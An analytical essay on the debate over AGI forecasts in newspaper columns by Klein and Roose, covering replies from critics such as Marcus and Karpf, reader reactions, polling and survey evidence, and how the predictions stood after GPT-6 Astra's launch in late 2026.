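Marcus's clearest example is multiplication. In a study he cites, o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, failed at problems such as multiplying a 20-digit number by a 19-digit one, which a good calculator gets right every time. In most fields, a tester can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it, because companies don't disclose everything they train their models on. But there are about 8 × 10³⁸ ways to pair a 20-digit number with a 19-digit one, far too many to memorise, so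 a model that gets these problems right must be following a rule.

Marcus thinks some of the problems will probably be solved in the next few years and others will take longer. He considers it far less likely that AGI is impossible, or that all the problems will be solved at nearly the same time, which he compares to a cartoon in which a scientist's proof includes the step "a miracle occurs".

This argument is strongest if the four problems are independent. If each then had an even chance of being solved within three years, the chance of solving all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But Marcus also says that a model this unreliable at arithmetic will be just as unreliable at everything else, which suggests that the problems have a common cause. If so, one advance might fix several at once, and the chance of solving all four could be much closer to 50%, so he would need some other reason to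 call it almost zero.

Marcus's complaint about missing evidence also fits Klein better than Roose, whose column came out nine days after Marcus's reply. Oman Observer's *AI will soon be smarter than humans*, a reprint of Roose's column, compares two OpenAI models on a hard mathematics competition. GPT-4o scored 9%, and o1, a reasoning model released several months later, scored 74%. Roose also quotes a partner at Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, who said that a quarter of its latest batch were using AI to write nearly all their code. He admits that today's methods might not lead to AGI without further breakthroughs. Readers can look up the evidence Roose gives, but it doesn't show that a model has the abilities on Marcus's list.

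Many researchers shared Marcus's doubts. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Klein gave his listeners little indication of this. But the question was about current approaches, not timing, so someone could have agreed with the 76% and still expected a better method the following year.

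### How Marcus's objections stand in late 2026

| Objection | Marcus's evidence in March 2025 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't generalise reliably | Failures at long multiplication | Much weaker, though not refuted, after new results in mathematics |
| Their reasoning is unreliable | Erratic errors, and analogies that broke down when testers varied them | Much weaker in mathematics and programming, less clear elsewhere |
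| They hallucinate | A rate of 33% on one measure | Still a practical problem |
| GPT-4.5 was a disappointment | Mixed reviews and a very high price | True of that model, but a poor guide to what came next |

His claims have held up worst in mathematics. He wrote that AI might soon replace average people in some tasks, but that replacing the best humans within a few years was "not going to happen". Within two years, an AI system had met the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and, Zvi reported, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. One joint proof, like one good report from Deep Research, can't show that a system generalises reliably, but the model can't have remembered a proof that nobody had written.

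The proof also came with a computer-checked version. A proof checker follows strict logical rules, so it can catch a model's mistakes even if the model is unreliable. This is close to the "neurosymbolic" AI that Marcus has long recommended, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He worried that America was neglecting this approach in favour of ever larger language models. His advice about how to build AI has arguably held up better than his pessimism about how soon it would get good.

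The multiplication example has changed in a similar way. One of Marcus's readers asked why language models that can identify their own weakness at arithmetic don't request a calculator. Agents can now use one, so employers have little reason to care whether the model has learned the rule, though cognitive scientists may still want to know.

Of his criticisms, the one about hallucination holds up best, and researchers were still building audits to measure such errors in 2026. In 2025, Roose wrote that factual mistakes were becoming rarer in newer models, while the essayist deBoer wrote in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that they were becoming more common as models grew more powerful. The two may have had different models and tests in mind. deBoer adds that hallucination is a problem however rarely it happens, because people can't leave a system alone with important work if it might suddenly invent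 something.

Marcus is right that occasional errors can be ruinous, but how often they happen matters a great deal. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. A tool can therefore go from unusable to useful without meeting Marcus's standard of solving hallucination in principle.

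Marcus was also right that GPT-4.5 disappointed people. OpenAI had worked on it for more than two years, apparently intending to call it GPT-5. He said xAI's Grok 3, fifteen times the size of its predecessor, was disappointing too, and he took this as a sign that bigger models no longer brought big improvements. But reasoning models such as o1 had already given companies another way to make progress, and GPT-4.5's poor reception showed little about how much progress that method would bring.

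### One word, one moment

Read thinks arguments over what counts as "real" AGI matter a great deal, though Roose had said they mostly wouldn't. He says people use the term for a godlike superintelligence, for software that can do office jobs, and for the point at which AI companies stop losing money. He also doubts that anyone could devise a proper test for AGI, because he sees intelligence as a social and cultural concept whose meaning changes, not a quantity a machine can have enough of.

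That last step goes too far. A tester can find out whether software does a tax accountant's work unaided without first settling what intelligence is. Getting everyone to accept a particular list of jobs as the test of AGI would be harder. Marcus called Buchanan's definition reasonable, and he needs some such definition for his own estimate of an "almost zero" chance of AGI to mean anything.

Read's better objection is that the term "AGI" turns a gradual process into a single event. In his newsletter he calls this event "a kind of eschatological product announcement", before which people can only prepare and after which they are no longer in control. He told Columbia Journalism Review that people imagine Dr Frankenstein throwing a switch, when AI has been changing business, politics and culture all along.

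Suppose that office work consists of 100 tasks and that software becomes able to do ten more of them each year. If AGI means being able to do 95 of them, it arrives in the tenth year. But that year looks much like the ninth, and employers have been rearranging jobs since the first, so readers told to watch for AGI would be watching for the wrong thing.

Roose can reply that he described a gradual change too, since he said that most institutions weren't ready even for the AI that already existed. He could remove AGI from much of the column without changing the argument. But he also wrote about AGI's "arrival" and the day a company announces it, and his dates make no sense unless they refer to an event. The launch of GPT-6 Astra suggests that Read was right about how such a day would feel. OpenAI's president left it to future observers to decide whether AGI had arrived, which would be odd if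 AGI arrived at one clear moment.

Read also thinks talk of imminent AGI helps companies, and Sam Altman in particular, raise money. The AI Now Institute goes further and calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything seems to deserve priority over anything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has said that people aren't organised to meet their climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. None of the columnists wrote anything like that, but Schmidt's reasoning is very close to what worries Karpf.

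### Karpf and the convenient miracle

Karpf doesn't claim to know that Klein is wrong. He says insiders have information he lacks, though they tend to be believers with reasons to be optimistic. But he is suspicious because AGI would be so convenient. He was writing in early 2025, when the Trump administration was dismantling much of the federal government, a measles outbreak was spreading and the NATO alliance looked to him functionally finished. He couldn't see a realistic way out. The kind of AGI that Altman and Dario Amodei describe would provide one, since it could replace fired officials, solve climate change and perhaps upend world politics.

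Karpf thinks Silicon Valley habitually reasons backwards from such futures. An investor who believes that AGI will arrive within ten years works out that it will need far more chips and energy than exist, and then assumes that the necessary breakthroughs will come. This is a good way to plot science fiction and a tolerable way to invest venture capital, because an investor can be wrong about most companies and still succeed. But a government that has wrecked its aviation agency can't assume that software will be good enough to direct aircraft by the time it is needed. Karpf says that science can produce miracles but not on a deadline, and that solving one hard problem usually exposes several more. He hears "a faint hint of desperation" in what Klein's sources say, and would rather people worked on current emergencies.

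Karpf's argument is a very good criticism of Schmidt, but it misses most of what Klein said. In the passage Karpf quotes from the Buchanan episode, Klein only lists unknowns and doesn't suggest that AGI will rescue anyone. He was presenting AGI as one more problem for a government that already had plenty.

Three days after that episode came out, the economist Cowen (2025) put something like Karpf's nightmare to Klein in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)*. He asked what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI and suggested starting with layoffs. Klein disagreed, saying that he had never accepted the argument that Musk's cuts to the civil service were preparation for AGI, and that he wanted to see the technology working before anyone lost their job to it.

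His example was drug development. He expected AI to propose much better candidate drugs within five to ten years, but somebody would still have to find animals and human volunteers to test them on. More good ideas would "overwhelm choke points somewhere", so some agencies might need more staff. When Cowen imagined a foreign aid agency run by 350 people plus AGI, Klein pointed out that vaccines still have to go into people's arms. "The AGI is not going to do that," he said. He added that a coherent idea of what aid is for would improve such an agency, and that people could work on that already. Much of this is similar to what Karpf argued.

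Roose also does fairly well on this test, because he doesn't use AGI as an excuse to neglect the present. In the Oman Observer's reprint of his column, he says most of the advice he has heard about preparing for AGI "boils down to things we should be doing anyway", such as modernising the energy system, improving cybersecurity and teaching people about AI.

Karpf is more persuasive about attention. Klein said there was a good chance AI would turn out to be "the thing that matters" about this era. Columbia Journalism Review put the idea to Read, who doubted that people looking back on a new cold war, the destruction in Gaza and the dismantling of the American state would decide chatbots had been the biggest thing. Nobody can settle that yet, but a columnist with room for one subject a week does leave out others, and Klein acknowledged how much else there was to cover.

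The suspicion about motives doesn't settle whether AGI is near either, because things people believe out of hope are sometimes true. Many believers in AGI also find the prospect unwelcome. Hofstadter was terrified, and the people Klein met in the Bay Area from 2018 on talked about calamity. deBoer's explanation covers the frightened as well as the hopeful. He thinks people are dissatisfied with modern life and naturally inclined to believe that they live at the most important moment in history, so they keep predicting the end of the world as they know it. His examples range from the Jacobins to a Xhosa girl whose prophecy led her people to slaughter their cattle and starve.

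He also cites the Human Genome Project, which excited serious scientists but, in his view, changed daily life much less than they had promised. This is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but not to ignore evidence about AI afterwards, because someone could have made the same argument against the steam engine.

### Which sceptics did they mean?

Roose warned against "hardened AI skeptics" who he said insisted that all the progress was "smoke and mirrors", but he didn't name any. Read noticed the same thing in the other columns. Klein didn't say which doubters he meant. Silver seemed to be answering two tweets by the journalists Noah Kulwin and Ken Klippenstein. Newton chose a real opponent, Marcus, but Marcus didn't fit Newton's description.

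Marcus wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton emailed him one afternoon, received notes in reply, and published his essay two hours later. Marcus thought some of the essay was "dead-on" but called it among the most poorly considered that Newton had written.

Karpf, a self-described fan of Newton's, gave a more useful reply in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He says that AI is real and that it is dangerous because it doesn't work as advertised, a view that fits neither of Newton's two camps neatly. His example is ShotSpotter, which sells police a system of microphones for locating gunfire. In 2012 The New York Times reported on whether such a system might invade people's privacy, a worry that makes most sense if the system works. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found ShotSpotter was wasting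 officers' time. Karpf says that police forces had by then spent millions on it, and he blames journalists who believed the marketing.

Roose and Newton warn that people who underestimate AI will be unprepared. With this example, Karpf warns of the opposite mistake, that a hospital or a court may do harm by overestimating AI and giving it work it can't do. Both mistakes can happen at once in different places, so a columnist who wants readers to be prepared ought to mention both.

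Karpf also accuses Newton of judging the two sides' predictions by different standards. Karpf admits that sceptics look bad because they have had to keep changing their claims about what AI can't do. But enthusiasts had promised that hallucinations would soon disappear and that GPT-5 would already be out. He proposes judging a failed prediction by how much power the person making it had. A struggling founder's exaggeration has little effect, but Musk may stop somebody from building a railway by saying that his tunnels will make high-speed trains pointless. This is a sensible rule for deciding whom a journalist should watch most closely, but it doesn't help decide who is likely to be right, because a sceptic's errors count even if the sceptic has no power.

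The most developed alternative to the columns came out in April 2025, too late for Klein or Roose to answer it. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will transform the world as those did, but that the transformation will probably take decades. After a method works in a laboratory, companies have to build products around it, people have to learn to use them, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators have to be satisfied. A better model doesn't remove the later delays. They followed this with "AGI Is Not a Milestone", which the AI Now Institute cites. If they are right, a company could build a system that meets Buchanan's definition of AGI and most people's work would stay much the same for years.

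Neither Newton's list of real uses nor Roose's complaint about smoke and mirrors rebuts this argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI is useful, improving and in some ways dangerous. A better reply is that people may adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity, because it needs no new wiring in the home and can help people install it. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by a third, to 400 million, in the three months between Newton's essay and Roose's column. But asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller change than rebuilding a hospital's procedures around one. Klein's remarks to Cowen about choke points are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than his introduction to the Buchanan episode is.

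In the columnists' defence, some people did hold the crude view. Read himself is often annoyed by smug, wholesale dismissals of AI on the social network Bluesky, and he told Columbia Journalism Review that Roose probably hears that AI is a scam every time he posts about it. Some published critics also hold views that evidence could hardly change. For example, deBoer writes that language models don't reason because of the way they work, and that for this purpose it "doesn't matter what LLMs can do". If so, no proof or program written by a model could count against his view. A columnist is entitled to answer opinions that many readers hold, even if no professor would defend them. But refuting those opinions doesn't show that AGI is near, and readers who had seen only the weak objections could easily think it did.

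The complaint that the columnists ignored the other side also needs qualifying. deBoer says Klein hasn't had a single AI sceptic on his show. But Marcus, who is one, had been a guest two years before the Buchanan episode, and he ended his reply by offering to come back. Read told Columbia Journalism Review that AI coverage was missing a prominent believer who would explain why AI would succeed where crypto had failed. Klein had at least begun to do so in 2023.

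### Defector's theory of Roose

Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* is by far the rudest of these replies, calling Roose a "world-historic stooge and imbecile". It responds to a Bluesky post, not the March column. In the post, Roose wrote that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is".

There are two good arguments among the insults. The first is that Roose's post defends a claim almost nobody disputes, that AI has some uses, in a way that makes larger claims look equally secure. A program can be useful without being intelligent or being the future. The second is that commercial success doesn't refute moral criticism, such as the charge that a technology harms workers. This also applies to Newton's evidence, because user numbers and investment show that AI will probably last, not that it will do good.

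The theory in the title is much weaker. Defector suggests that Roose sincerely believes everyone is just trying to pick winners, and that he has picked the rich and powerful men behind AI. It cites his earlier enthusiasm for crypto, which is fair evidence about his judgment but not his motives. His most famous column, from 2023, fits the theory badly because it embarrassed Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, in the second week of its most important launch in years.

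### Did leaders need telling?

Klein also had defenders, including Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who is usually optimistic about AI. In a post on X that Marcus discusses, Mollick responded to Klein's statement by urging leaders and policymakers to consider AGI "a real possibility in the near future". This is easier to defend than Klein's statement because it claims less about the date.

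Marcus replied that the idea that AGI is near was already getting plenty of attention. He wrote that Biden's adviser believed it, as did Musk, who was then close to Trump, Altman, Amodei and several Times journalists, and that the British and American governments had set up research centres largely on that premise. But his list is mostly of people who talk about AGI, and people can hear an idea often without planning for it.

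Marcus's better point is that if leaders should consider that AGI may be near, as Mollick advised, they should also consider that it may not be. He thought policymakers were neglecting this second possibility. He argued that limits on chip exports and huge spending on data centres rest almost entirely on the assumption that language models will soon lead to AGI. If they don't, America may have spent a fortune on the wrong technology while cutting the research that could have found a better one. He overstates this a little, since a government might want to keep advanced chips from a rival's army whether or not AGI is coming. But Klein interviewed a former White House adviser at length and could easily have asked what the government should do if the forecast was wrong.

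The one thing Marcus applauded in the episode was Buchanan's call for "intellectual humility" near the end, which he took as a gentle rebuke to Klein for being so sure about the date. Klein emailed him to say that Marcus had probably misread it, and that Buchanan was talking more about what to do than about when AGI would come. Marcus added the correction to his post and accepted that Klein might well be right. The quotation supports Klein, because Buchanan said that a person can look at the trend and conclude that AGI is "coming pretty soon" without having a 14-point plan for 2027. Buchanan's doubts about the next four years, earlier in the same interview, would have supported Marcus better.

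## How did readers respond, and did the columns change any minds?

Marcus, Read and Karpf published replies to the columns. Most newspaper readers leave no record of what they thought, and those who comment feel strongly enough to write, so reader comments show what kinds of reactions the columns got but not how common each was.

### What Times readers wrote

Readers of Klein's "This Changes Everything" could recommend each other's comments. Members of LessWrong, a forum where many people had worried about AI for years, copied the most recommended comments into a post titled *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers*.

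- The top comment (910 recommendations) came from a parent who had taught a daughter chess and held back for years so that she could win sometimes. When she was thirteen she drew level, then suddenly won every game. The parent thought humanity was about to start losing every game to AI.
- The next (877) complained that no technology had been "potentially more transformative and less desired or asked for by the public".
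- A third (790) called Sundar Pichai arrogant for ranking AI above electricity and fire, and listed more important projects, such as ending poverty.
- A fourth (682) came from someone who had lived among AI workers in the Bay Area. Asked why they build something they think may end in calamity, this reader answered "money".

Only the parent plainly shares the fear that machines will overtake people. The other three are angry at the people building AI, and none of their comments requires believing that AGI is near. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben reacted similarly to Klein's and Friedman's columns. He asked "What's the rush?" and pointed out that engineers had made solar and wind power the cheapest on earth without AI.

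The four totals add up to 3,259, but one reader can recommend several comments, so as few as 910 people could be behind them. Readers can't vote a comment down, and early comments have longer to collect votes. Some LessWrong members wanted to learn from the chess story how to talk to the public. Another replied that surveys and focus groups would show which arguments work on Times readers, so nobody needed to guess. (This member's company sold them.)

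The evidence on Roose's March 2025 column is weaker still. A blogger scornful of AI enthusiasts copied 27 of the comments and sorted them, filing ten under "realism" and three under "on ketamine". The proportions mostly reflect the blogger's own judgment. One reader counted eleven uses of "I believe" and compared the column to the Nicene Creed. Another wrote that "I believe" is not the same as "Here's the evidence", which is a fair criticism of the opening, but the column cites test scores further down. A third called the column a "thoroughly uncritical regurgitation of the claims of an industry".

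Two readers drew on their own experience at work, much as Klein drew on what his callers told him. One, who works in AI, agreed with Roose "100%". The other, at a large technology company, said that AI couldn't build complex systems and that AGI was probably never going to happen. Four others wrote mainly about jobs. One of them asked who could afford to buy anything if most people were out of work, and another asked what work there would be for all the babies that natalists want.

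Letters are filtered further because editors choose which ones to print. The New York Times' *Are the Warnings About A.I. Overblown?* (2023) contained seven letters responding to a front-page news report on the extinction statement, not to a column. One writer compared the signatories to Icarus reminding everyone to wear sunscreen. Another suggested pulling out the plug. The headline gave the editors some reason to favour letters from doubters.

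When Klein's podcast asked listeners for questions in April 2023, those it received were "overwhelmingly focused on artificial intelligence", according to The New York Times' *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023). Usually, no single topic dominates. The focus on AI isn't surprising, since Klein had recently written and spoken about little else, but GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause had also come out since his column. The questions suggest that listeners were interested in AI, but not that they agreed with Klein about it.

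### Too mild for what it claimed

LessWrong readers had welcomed Klein's 2023 column. The member who posted the chess comment found it "surprisingly sympathetic" and was pleased that it quoted Paul Christiano and linked to the forum. Those readers already held the view, so their approval doesn't show that the column persuaded anyone.

Two years later, readers responded less warmly to the Buchanan interview. In the forum's thread on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one commenter argued that the government clearly didn't know, because officials who did would be trying to nationalise or ban the technology instead of wondering what to do. The companies had openly said they would upend the balance of power, and the commenter thought anyone who took that seriously would want immediate action.

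This commenter was "very skeptical" that the laboratories were right about the date, yet wanted a much stronger response than Klein, who thought they were right. The commenter expected AGI to be far worse than Klein did. The commenter thought no reasonable person could put the chance of superintelligence by 2028 below 10%, and that 10% was risk enough. Roose's case for preparing is supported by an insurance calculation, which multiplies the probability of a loss by its size. The commenter's probability is lower but the loss is far larger, so the result can easily be higher. But a drastic measure also has to work, and nationalising a laboratory would change who controls a dangerous system without necessarily making it safer.

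Klein was frustrated too. He told Buchanan that if AI was so big, "nobody can quite explain what it is we need to do". Elsewhere in the thread, one commenter pointed out that the interview described an administration that had already left office, and another doubted that something as large and incoherent as "the government" could know anything complicated. The handful of people arguing in this thread shouldn't be taken to represent everyone who worries about AI.

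Roose's conversation with Sydney had divided the same circles in 2023. In *AI #1*, Zvi wrote that people who had not previously "freaked out" about AI were now doing so. But he was describing reactions to the chatbot's behaviour in general, and he titled his section on Roose "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story".

### People who said something had changed

A few readers did report a change in themselves. The novelist Mary Gaitskill wrote in UnHerd that she had been "somewhat repelled" when her editor suggested she talk to a chatbot, but wanted to after she came across Roose's conversation with Sydney. She already found AI frightening before then. A member of another forum concerned with AI risk shared a message from a friend who called Klein's 2023 column the scariest article they had read so far and was afraid they hadn't been taking the subject very seriously.

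That message is close to what Klein hoped for, but it is one person's remark, relayed by someone who was pleased to hear it, and readers who were unmoved had no reason to write. A strong reaction also doesn't show that a reader changed their mind. The day after the Sydney transcript came out, the law professor Michael Dorf (2023) called it "fascinating" and "deeply disturbing" in *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal*. He used it to discuss whether AI could be sentient, a question Roose had already answered with a no.

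The columns' effect on officials is harder to trace, although several of the columns were written largely for them. Roose is the source of the claim that Sydney came up in congressional hearings, and he doesn't name the hearings or say who raised it. Even with a transcript, it would be hard to tell whether the column had changed a legislator's mind or supplied an anecdote to one who already wanted to regulate AI.

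### An experiment with headlines

Experiments can give better evidence than anecdotes because the researcher decides who reads what. In the best experiment on this kind of coverage, Hoes and Gilardi (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025) tested the common complaint that talk of AI ending the world makes people care less about the harm it is already doing. They ran the experiment three times in 2024 with people recruited through the survey company Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

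Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

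The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms after existential headlines | When first tested | In the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
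| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, no clear effect |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, no clear effect |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about three or four false positives (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

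A critic would point to the one drop, of 0.42. It didn't recur in the third study, which was larger. That study reported an effect of +0.11 with a P value of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

Some people have drawn stronger conclusions from this experiment than it supports. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more carefully in the University of Zurich's press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiment is about individuals, who can worry about two things at once, whereas a legislative committee or a newspaper has limited time and space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large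 Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) acknowledges that such talk could distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only future systems, and explicitly played down current harms. Roose's 2025 column doesn't fit that description well, because he recommended measures such as better cybersecurity.

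The experiment also has limits as evidence about the columns. Five headlines take a minute to read and have no narrator, whereas a column is a long account of what frightened a writer the reader may have trusted for years. That might make a column more persuasive, or its length might give a sceptical reader more to object to. Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask when people expected AGI, which was the main thing Klein and Roose wanted readers to reconsider in 2025.

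Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaigning organisations, report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They have an interest in finding messages that work, but their finding about jobs is consistent with the worry about jobs in some comments on Roose's column.

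### What the polls can't show

Worry about AI was common before any of these columns appeared. In a January 2023 Monmouth University telephone poll of 805 American adults, 55% said they were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. Only 60% of the 2023 sample had heard of products like ChatGPT.

Pew Research Center has more often asked the milder question of whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. AI Impacts has the longest-running survey of expected AGI dates, though it asks researchers, not the public.

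| Survey date | Result | Columns since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Pew: 38% more concerned than excited | |
| August 2023 | Pew: 52% | Roose on Sydney, Klein, Friedman, Noonan, Brooks on Hofstadter |
| Autumn 2023 | AI Impacts: even chance of machines doing every task by 2047, down from 2059 | |
| August 2024 | Pew: 51% | Brooks, by then an optimist |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts: 2042 | Newton, the same month |
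| June 2025 | Pew: 50% | Silver, Klein, Roose |

Neither the 14-point jump in 2023 nor the flat line after March 2025 shows much about whether the columns changed minds. Between December 2022 and August 2023, ChatGPT spread to millions of people, GPT-4 came out, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments* suggests that ChatGPT drew interest and money into AI, and that concern about existential risk followed. The columnists were reacting to the products too, so columns and polls could move together even if the columns persuaded no one. A poll in September 2026 would also have picked up the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

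AI Impacts ran its latest survey three months before Klein and Roose published their 2025 columns, so the columns can't have caused the researchers' dates to move to 2042.

A national poll would also miss a column's effect, even if nothing else happened that month. Suppose two million of America's roughly 260 million adults read the column and 5% of them changed their minds, a very high share for one column. That is 100,000 people, or 0.04% of adults, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If every reader changed their mind, the total would move by only 0.8 points, still well within that margin. If the columns mattered, it was probably through a few influential readers, whom polls can't identify.

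### A study that would settle it

An experiment could still measure how a column affects its readers' views. Researchers would recruit people who hadn't read it and randomly give them the full column, a version with the same facts but no first-person story, or a column about something else. They would ask everyone how likely AGI is to arrive by a stated year, with AGI defined in the question, and what governments should do about it. Participants would answer before reading, right afterwards and a month later. The version without the story is needed because, as with the experiments on converts, a column could persuade through its facts alone.

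The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is roughly

n ≈ 16 × (σ/d)²

where σ is how widely people's answers vary and d is the smallest shift worth detecting. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, detecting a shift of 5 points takes about 580 people per group, or some 1,700 in all. The difference between the two versions of the column would probably be smaller. Detecting 2 points would take 3,600 per group, or 10,800 in all, which happens to be the total that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

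The Times could run a more realistic test by emailing a column to half of a random sample of its subscribers and later surveying the whole sample. If only a fifth of recipients opened the email, the average effect would shrink to a fifth and the sample would have to be 25 times as large, but the paper has millions of subscribers. Officials are too few and too busy for either design. For them, someone would have to go through memos, calendars and draft legislation, and ask staff what the minister or senator had been given to read before changing position.

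## How have the predictions about AGI held up?

Some of the dates forecast in the columns have now arrived. Readers can check a forecast only if it names an event and says when it should happen, and many of the columns' most memorable sentences do neither. Klein said people were about to enter an era unlike any before it, but nothing in particular would show that to be wrong. In early December 2026, Business Standard reported Sam Altman's prediction that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" before 2028. That prediction has a date but no specific event, so people could still disagree in 2028 about whether it came true.

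The forecasts below are the ones that come closest to passing this test, plus a few well-known ones that fail it. A forecast is "met" if the event happened in its window, "not met" if the window closed without it, and "open" if there is still time.

| Who | Forecast | Window | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, March 2025 | An AI company will claim to have created AGI | By the end of 2027, probably in 2026 or 2027 | Met in substance, though not in a formal statement |
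| Roose | People will argue about whether it is "real" AGI | When the claim comes | Met |
| Roose | Those arguments mostly won't matter | None | Not checkable |
| Roose, by implication | AGI itself arrives | 2026 | Open for a few more weeks, and disputed |
| Roose | Powerful AI generates trillions of dollars in economic value | By 2035 | Open |
| Klein, March 2025 | AI can do basically anything a person can do at a computer, better than most people | Two or three years | Open |
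| Coding firms, as relayed by Klein | Humans write less than half of new code | By the end of 2026 | Met at Anthropic, by its own account; unclear elsewhere |
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Transformative AI is likely | Before the end of the decade | Open, if people can agree on "transformative" |
| Marcus, March 2025 | "Almost zero chance" of AGI | Two to three years | Open |
| Marcus | AI won't replace the best humans | "A few years" | Open, but weaker after the mathematics of 2026 |
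| Newport, August 2025 | Current methods will bring better products but no more large leaps | None | Not strictly checkable; 2026 counts against it |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | AI will take decades to transform the economy | Decades | Open |

Ludditus' *Not everyone is dumb regarding AI. But many are* (2025) reprints the part of Roose's column that contains the forecast about trillions of dollars.

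The forecasts that have come true are about what companies say, how people respond, and how one company writes its own software. Almost every forecast about AGI itself is still unresolved, partly because easy forecasts tend to resolve first. A count of correct forecasts in December 2026 would therefore overstate Roose's accuracy.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about eighteen months after Roose's column. At a briefing for reporters that day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date AGI's creation to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Information Age quoted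 him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had claimed to have reached AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI says the model likely marks the onset of AGI. Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials. Both descriptions seem accurate. OpenAI's president was speaking at the company's own launch, so it is hard to treat the remarks as those of a private individual, and Roose's forecast has come true in substance. Someone could still dispute that for lack of a formal claim, and the forecast allows until the end of 2027 for one.

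Altman was less keen on the word. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before the launch he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". In January 2025 he had said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by that August, as Wallace-Wells noted, he was telling CNBC that AGI was not "a superuseful term". Altman and Brockman may both have been sincere, but the combination was also convenient for OpenAI, which got headlines about AGI without committing to a definition that anyone could use against it.

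Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000. According to Business Today (2026), Brockman reshared the claim and added that the AGI era was beginning, regardless of which model people thought had started it.

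TechSpot pointed out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. AGI can't have arrived both by March and in September unless the word meant something different each time.

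### The arguments over definitions

Roose expected a dispute about definitions, and one began within hours. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the announcement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Business Today, Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and said Astra met only one or two points.

He had been kinder to the model itself in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written on launch day, where he called it impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it appeared to build explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar situations, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. He wrote that "THE key question" was how robust this ability was, and he expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. At the end of 2024, he had made a bet about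 ten tasks with Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher whom Roose quoted on the "near-consensus" about AGI. Marcus wanted to see Astra attempt those tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them.

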